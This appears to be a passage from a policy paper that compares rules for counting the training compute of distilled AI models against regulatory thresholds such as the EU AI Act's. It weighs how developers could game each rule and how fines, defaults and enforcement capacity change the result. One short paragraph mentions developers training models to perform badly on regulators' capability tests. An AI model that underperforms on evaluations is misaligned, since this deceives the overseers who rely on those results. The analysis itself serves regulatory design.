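| Student-only | 3.6 × 10²⁴. Distilling is legal, so there is nothing to catch. | 3.6 × 10²⁴, for the same reason. | 3.6 × 10²⁴, for the same reason. |
| Generation | 3.6 × 10²⁴. The developer hides its teacher, risking $2 million to save $5 million. | 4.4 × 10²⁴. Auditors would probably find a hidden teacher, but they can't see the vendor's. | 9.9 × 10²⁴. Both false reports cost more than they save. |
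| Generation with a public-data exemption | 3.6 × 10²⁴. The developer hides its teacher or publishes the text. | 3.6 × 10²⁴ if exclusive use of the text is worth less than $5 million, otherwise 4.4 × 10²⁴. | 3.6 × 10²⁴ if exclusive use is worth less than $5 million. Otherwise it publishes part of the text or trains without a teacher, for about 10²⁵. |
| Inheritance | 3.6 × 10²⁴. Hiding the teacher costs no more than under the generation rule. | 9.2 × 10²⁴. Buying text works only if the developer claims that the teacher was almost as small as the student. | 9.9 × 10²⁴. The developer does best to train without a teacher, and all of that training counts. |
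| Sharing, in equal parts | 3.6 × 10²⁴. The developer hides its teacher. | 4.2 × 10²⁴. Tiny extra students are cheap and legal. | 4.2 × 10²⁴, for the same reason. |

No rule resists gaming when the regulator can check almost nothing. Under the broader rules, an honest developer reports 1.16 × 10²⁵ or 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP and takes on the duties, while one that hides its teacher reports 3.6 × 10²⁴ and avoids them. Under the student-only rule, both report 3.6 × 10²⁴. A broad rule therefore gives such a regulator little beyond what honest companies volunteer.

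At medium capacity, an inheritance rule leaves the least room for gaming. A buyer who doesn't know the teacher's size can sincerely guess a total below the threshold under a generation rule, but would have to be somewhat dishonest to do so under an inheritance rule.

A rule that divides the teacher's compute among its students can be gamed even when the regulator can see everything, because a company can train tiny extra students to reduce each model's share. These students are real models, and the rule allows them. Equal shares are the weakest version, but dividing the teacher's compute in proportion to each student's training compute still favours companies with many products.

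Anyone can game the student-only rule without lying, so enforcement makes no difference to its score. The reference student doesn't show the incentive very well, because an equally good model trained without a teacher would also fall just below the EU threshold. A slightly better model trained without a teacher would exceed the threshold, and using distillation to reach the same quality would cost about $2 million more but save $5 million in duties.

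### Related companies and undocumented data

Treating related companies as one developer stops a company from lowering its count by moving the teacher model into a subsidiary, provided the regulator has legal access to the subsidiary's records. This rule has no effect on a truly independent vendor.

Default values deal with vendors better. Under the EU's carbon border charge, importers of goods such as steel and cement who lack verified figures for production emissions must use default figures, which include a mark-up, so cleaner producers have a reason to document their emissions. A compute rule could likewise assume that undocumented synthetic text came from a 400-billion-parameter teacher whose developer discarded half the output. A buyer would need evidence of a smaller teacher to report less compute. At medium capacity, this would raise the generation rule's score from 4.4 × 10²⁴ to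 9.9 × 10²⁴, the highest score any rule can get.

The default has to be close to the top of the plausible range. If it assumed a teacher of 130 billion parameters, a developer that had bought text from a larger one would claim to have lost its records and report 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Slovakia's experience with fixed minimum taxes suggests that many developers would choose the default in this way. *Corporate Minimum Tax and the Elasticity of Taxable Income* found that many companies that had reported no taxable income moved straight to the new minimum.

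Defaults have other weaknesses. They apply only when the regulator knows that the text is synthetic, so they do little at low capacity, where the developer can deny using a teacher at all. They also penalise honest buyers of text from closed models. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish estimation methods, acceptable error margins and documentation templates, which would make honest estimates easier. Regulators could add a table of typical sizes for closed models, based on confidential figures from the companies that sell them.

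The tenfold multiplier that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest works like a default for the whole teacher, since it requires only the student's training compute and the fact that the student is distilled. A regulator could go further and presume that every model is distilled unless its developer documents otherwise. The reference student would start at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer would have to disclose its records to lower that to 1.16 × 10²⁵. For a developer with no records, the presumption would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ under a student-only rule. Many developers with small, harmless models would have to produce paperwork to avoid the duties.

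### A general anti-avoidance clause

*Training Compute Thresholds* warns that each new definition of training compute encourages designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. Many countries' tax laws address a similar problem with a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets the authority ignore arrangements made mainly to avoid tax. A compute law could likewise let the regulator ignore steps taken mainly to lower a model's compute total. The EU's general principle that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts is similar in spirit, but it contains no test of the developer's purpose, and the Commission lists specific exclusions.

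Such a clause would work best against steps that have no other use, such as training 99 tiny students that never go on sale. Under the sharing rule, the reference developer needs only eight of these students to get below the threshold, for about $270,000. If losing the case meant a $15 million fine as well as the duties, a 24% chance of losing would be enough to make this unattractive.

Without a fine, the clause would be weak. If the developer lost, it would only have to take on the $5 million of duties it would have had anyway, so trying to avoid them would be worthwhile unless the chance of losing was above about 95%. Lawmakers may hesitate to fine companies for steps that the rest of the law allows. They could compromise by fining only developers that had not disclosed the arrangement in advance.

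The clause would rarely succeed against distillation, which makes models cheaper to run, or against outsourcing, for which Arcee had sound commercial reasons. A regulator would need internal messages or plans to show the main purpose, so the clause adds little if the regulator has limited capacity. It also makes the law less predictable for honest developers, who want to know early which duties will apply.

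### Designation by capability

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its compute total is low, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that because this route exists, the compute threshold does not need to be perfect.

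Designation weakens the incentive to game the count, because the Commission can designate a model that is plainly among the strongest even if its count is lower. But a developer can still gain time by getting below the threshold. A designated model's duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, whereas a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is subject to them from the moment it crosses the threshold, even if the provider never notifies anyone. The developer therefore avoids the duties for as long as the AI Office takes to notice the model, test it and reach a decision. The safety unit has about 40 staff, so this could take most of the model's commercial life.

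The standard also changes over time under the guidelines, because it covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The reference student is about as good as an ordinary model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest models use more than ten times as much, so the Commission would probably have no grounds to designate it. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed standard instead. As Pistillo and Villalobos record, it covered models expected to perform as well on benchmarks as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A fixed standard would cover more models every year as methods improved, including distilled ones, but lawmakers later dropped the wording.

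A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also use benchmark results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and the reference student exceeds it by only 16%. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, so an honest developer may have to meet them only briefly. The developer must comply while it waits for a decision, and it bears the burden of proof. Even so, the possibility of exemption reduces the benefit of gaming for developers with the best case for one. Under an inheritance rule, the same student's total would be six times the threshold, which would make the argument harder to win even though the student was no more capable.

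Developers could game capability tests too, for example by training a model to do badly on the tests regulators use. That would usually lose them more business than leaving a line out of a report, because customers also look at benchmarks.

### Duties on companies

A law that applied to companies instead of models could avoid much of the argument about which compute belongs to which student. The reference developer used 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the teacher, the text and the student. A threshold on the company's total compute would count all of it once. Training tiny extra students would raise the total, and keeping the teacher off the market would not lower it. Buying the text from an independent vendor would lower it by only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13%.

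Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations, partly to avoid having to define particular kinds of compute precisely. Casper and colleagues also mention regulating developers or model families, so that closely related models don't go through nearly identical checks, but they leave the details to others. California already places most duties on the company, but the counting rule still determines which companies the law covers, because coverage depends on the compute used for a single model.

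Company-level rules are weak against an entrant that buys its teacher's text. The entrant itself uses only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of what the teacher's owner used for an identical student. A spending test would narrow the gap, since the entrant's $13 million would include the price of the data, but the owner's spending would be about $67 million. No limit between those figures covers both companies, and a limit below $13 million would also cover many companies that make nothing dangerous. Company-level duties are therefore hard for large laboratories to game, but they hardly affect small companies with strong distilled models. To cover those companies, a regulator would need designation by capability or a counting rule for individual models.

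### Accuracy and burden

A rule that is hard to game can still give a poor estimate of what a model can do. The table compares each rule's total with the compute needed to train an equally good model without a teacher. It does this for the reference student and for a second student of the same size that learned from only a thousand of the teacher's tokens, too few to noticeably affect it.

| Counting rule | Reference student: count relative to capability | Student that barely used the teacher | Records the regulator needs |
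|---|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 0.4 | 1.0 | The student's training |
| Generation | 1.2 | 1.0 | Also the teacher's size and all the tokens it wrote |
| Inheritance | 6.0 | 14 | Also the teacher's training |
| Sharing, ten students | 0.9 | 2.3 | Also every student of the teacher |

Inheritance leaves the least room for gaming at medium capacity, but it is the least accurate rule. It would also impose duties on companies whose student models gained almost nothing from a large teacher, and the regulator would have to spend time on those companies.

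The generation rule's good result is partly luck. Its total matches the student's capability because the reference developer generated a lot of text with a large teacher. If a student learned to reason from a few billion well-chosen tokens, the rule would add almost nothing to the total, however much the student had improved, so even perfect enforcement could miss that student.

Every counting rule misses some sources of capability. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much more when its developer gives it tools, such as web search or a coding environment, and these involve no training compute. The rules also give no extra weight to reasoning training, despite its large gains per FLOP.

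For a regulator with medium capacity, a generation rule that sets high default values and treats related companies as one leaves as little room for gaming as an inheritance rule without defaults. It also requires fewer records and gives a more accurate total. Lawmakers would still need to narrow the public-data exemption, for instance with the six-month rule that Casper and colleagues propose. Otherwise, a developer could get its total to 3.6 × 10²⁴ by publishing its text. For a regulator with low capacity, a student-only rule with a lower threshold is better. The regulator would also designate unusually strong student models by capability.

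### Assumptions that would change the ranking

The size of the fine matters as much as the number of inspectors. Hiding a teacher costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile when

q < C / (C + fine)

where q is the chance of detection and C is the cost of the duties. With duties of $5 million and a fine of $15 million, the limit is 25%. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, it is 83%, so even a regulator that caught four in five hidden teachers would not deter the developer. At medium capacity, the generation and inheritance rules would then do no better than the student-only rule.

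Large companies have much more to lose in Europe. The maximum EU fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, which lowers the limit to less than 2%. If the company expected a fine of that size, it would not hide its teacher model even from a regulator with low capacity, and the broader rules would work well. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and companies may expect fines far below the maximum.

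The cost of the duties can also reverse the ranking. If they cost only $1 million because the company already has another model with systemic-risk duties, hiding the teacher is no longer worth a 10% risk of detection, and both generation and inheritance resist gaming at low capacity. If crossing the threshold could delay a release at a cost of $50 million, the detection rate needed to deter hiding rises to 77%. Rates of 80% or 90% would barely be enough, and the longer-trained teacher would be worth its $12 million cost. Lawmakers who attach heavier duties to a threshold would therefore need to raise the fines too.

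The vendor route is the most sensitive entry in the comparison. It still works at medium capacity because the assumed chance of detection is 15%, but it would fail if that chance were above 20%. A few well-chosen requests to large data vendors might raise the chance enough, and the generation rule would then score as well as inheritance without any default values.

The savings from distillation are uncertain as well. The formulas give a factor of 2.75 for the reference student. If the true factor were close to ten, Pistillo and Villalobos's upper estimate, an equally good model trained without a teacher would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The student-only rule would then count a tenth of that compute and the generation rule about a third. The inheritance rule would count 1.7 times as much, which would make it the most accurate of the three.

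Small teachers would have the opposite effect. If an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens could write equally useful text, the student's total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the student-only rule, 3.8 × 10²⁴ under the generation rule and 4.7 × 10²⁴ under inheritance. These totals are close enough that the regulator could use the rule with the least paperwork.
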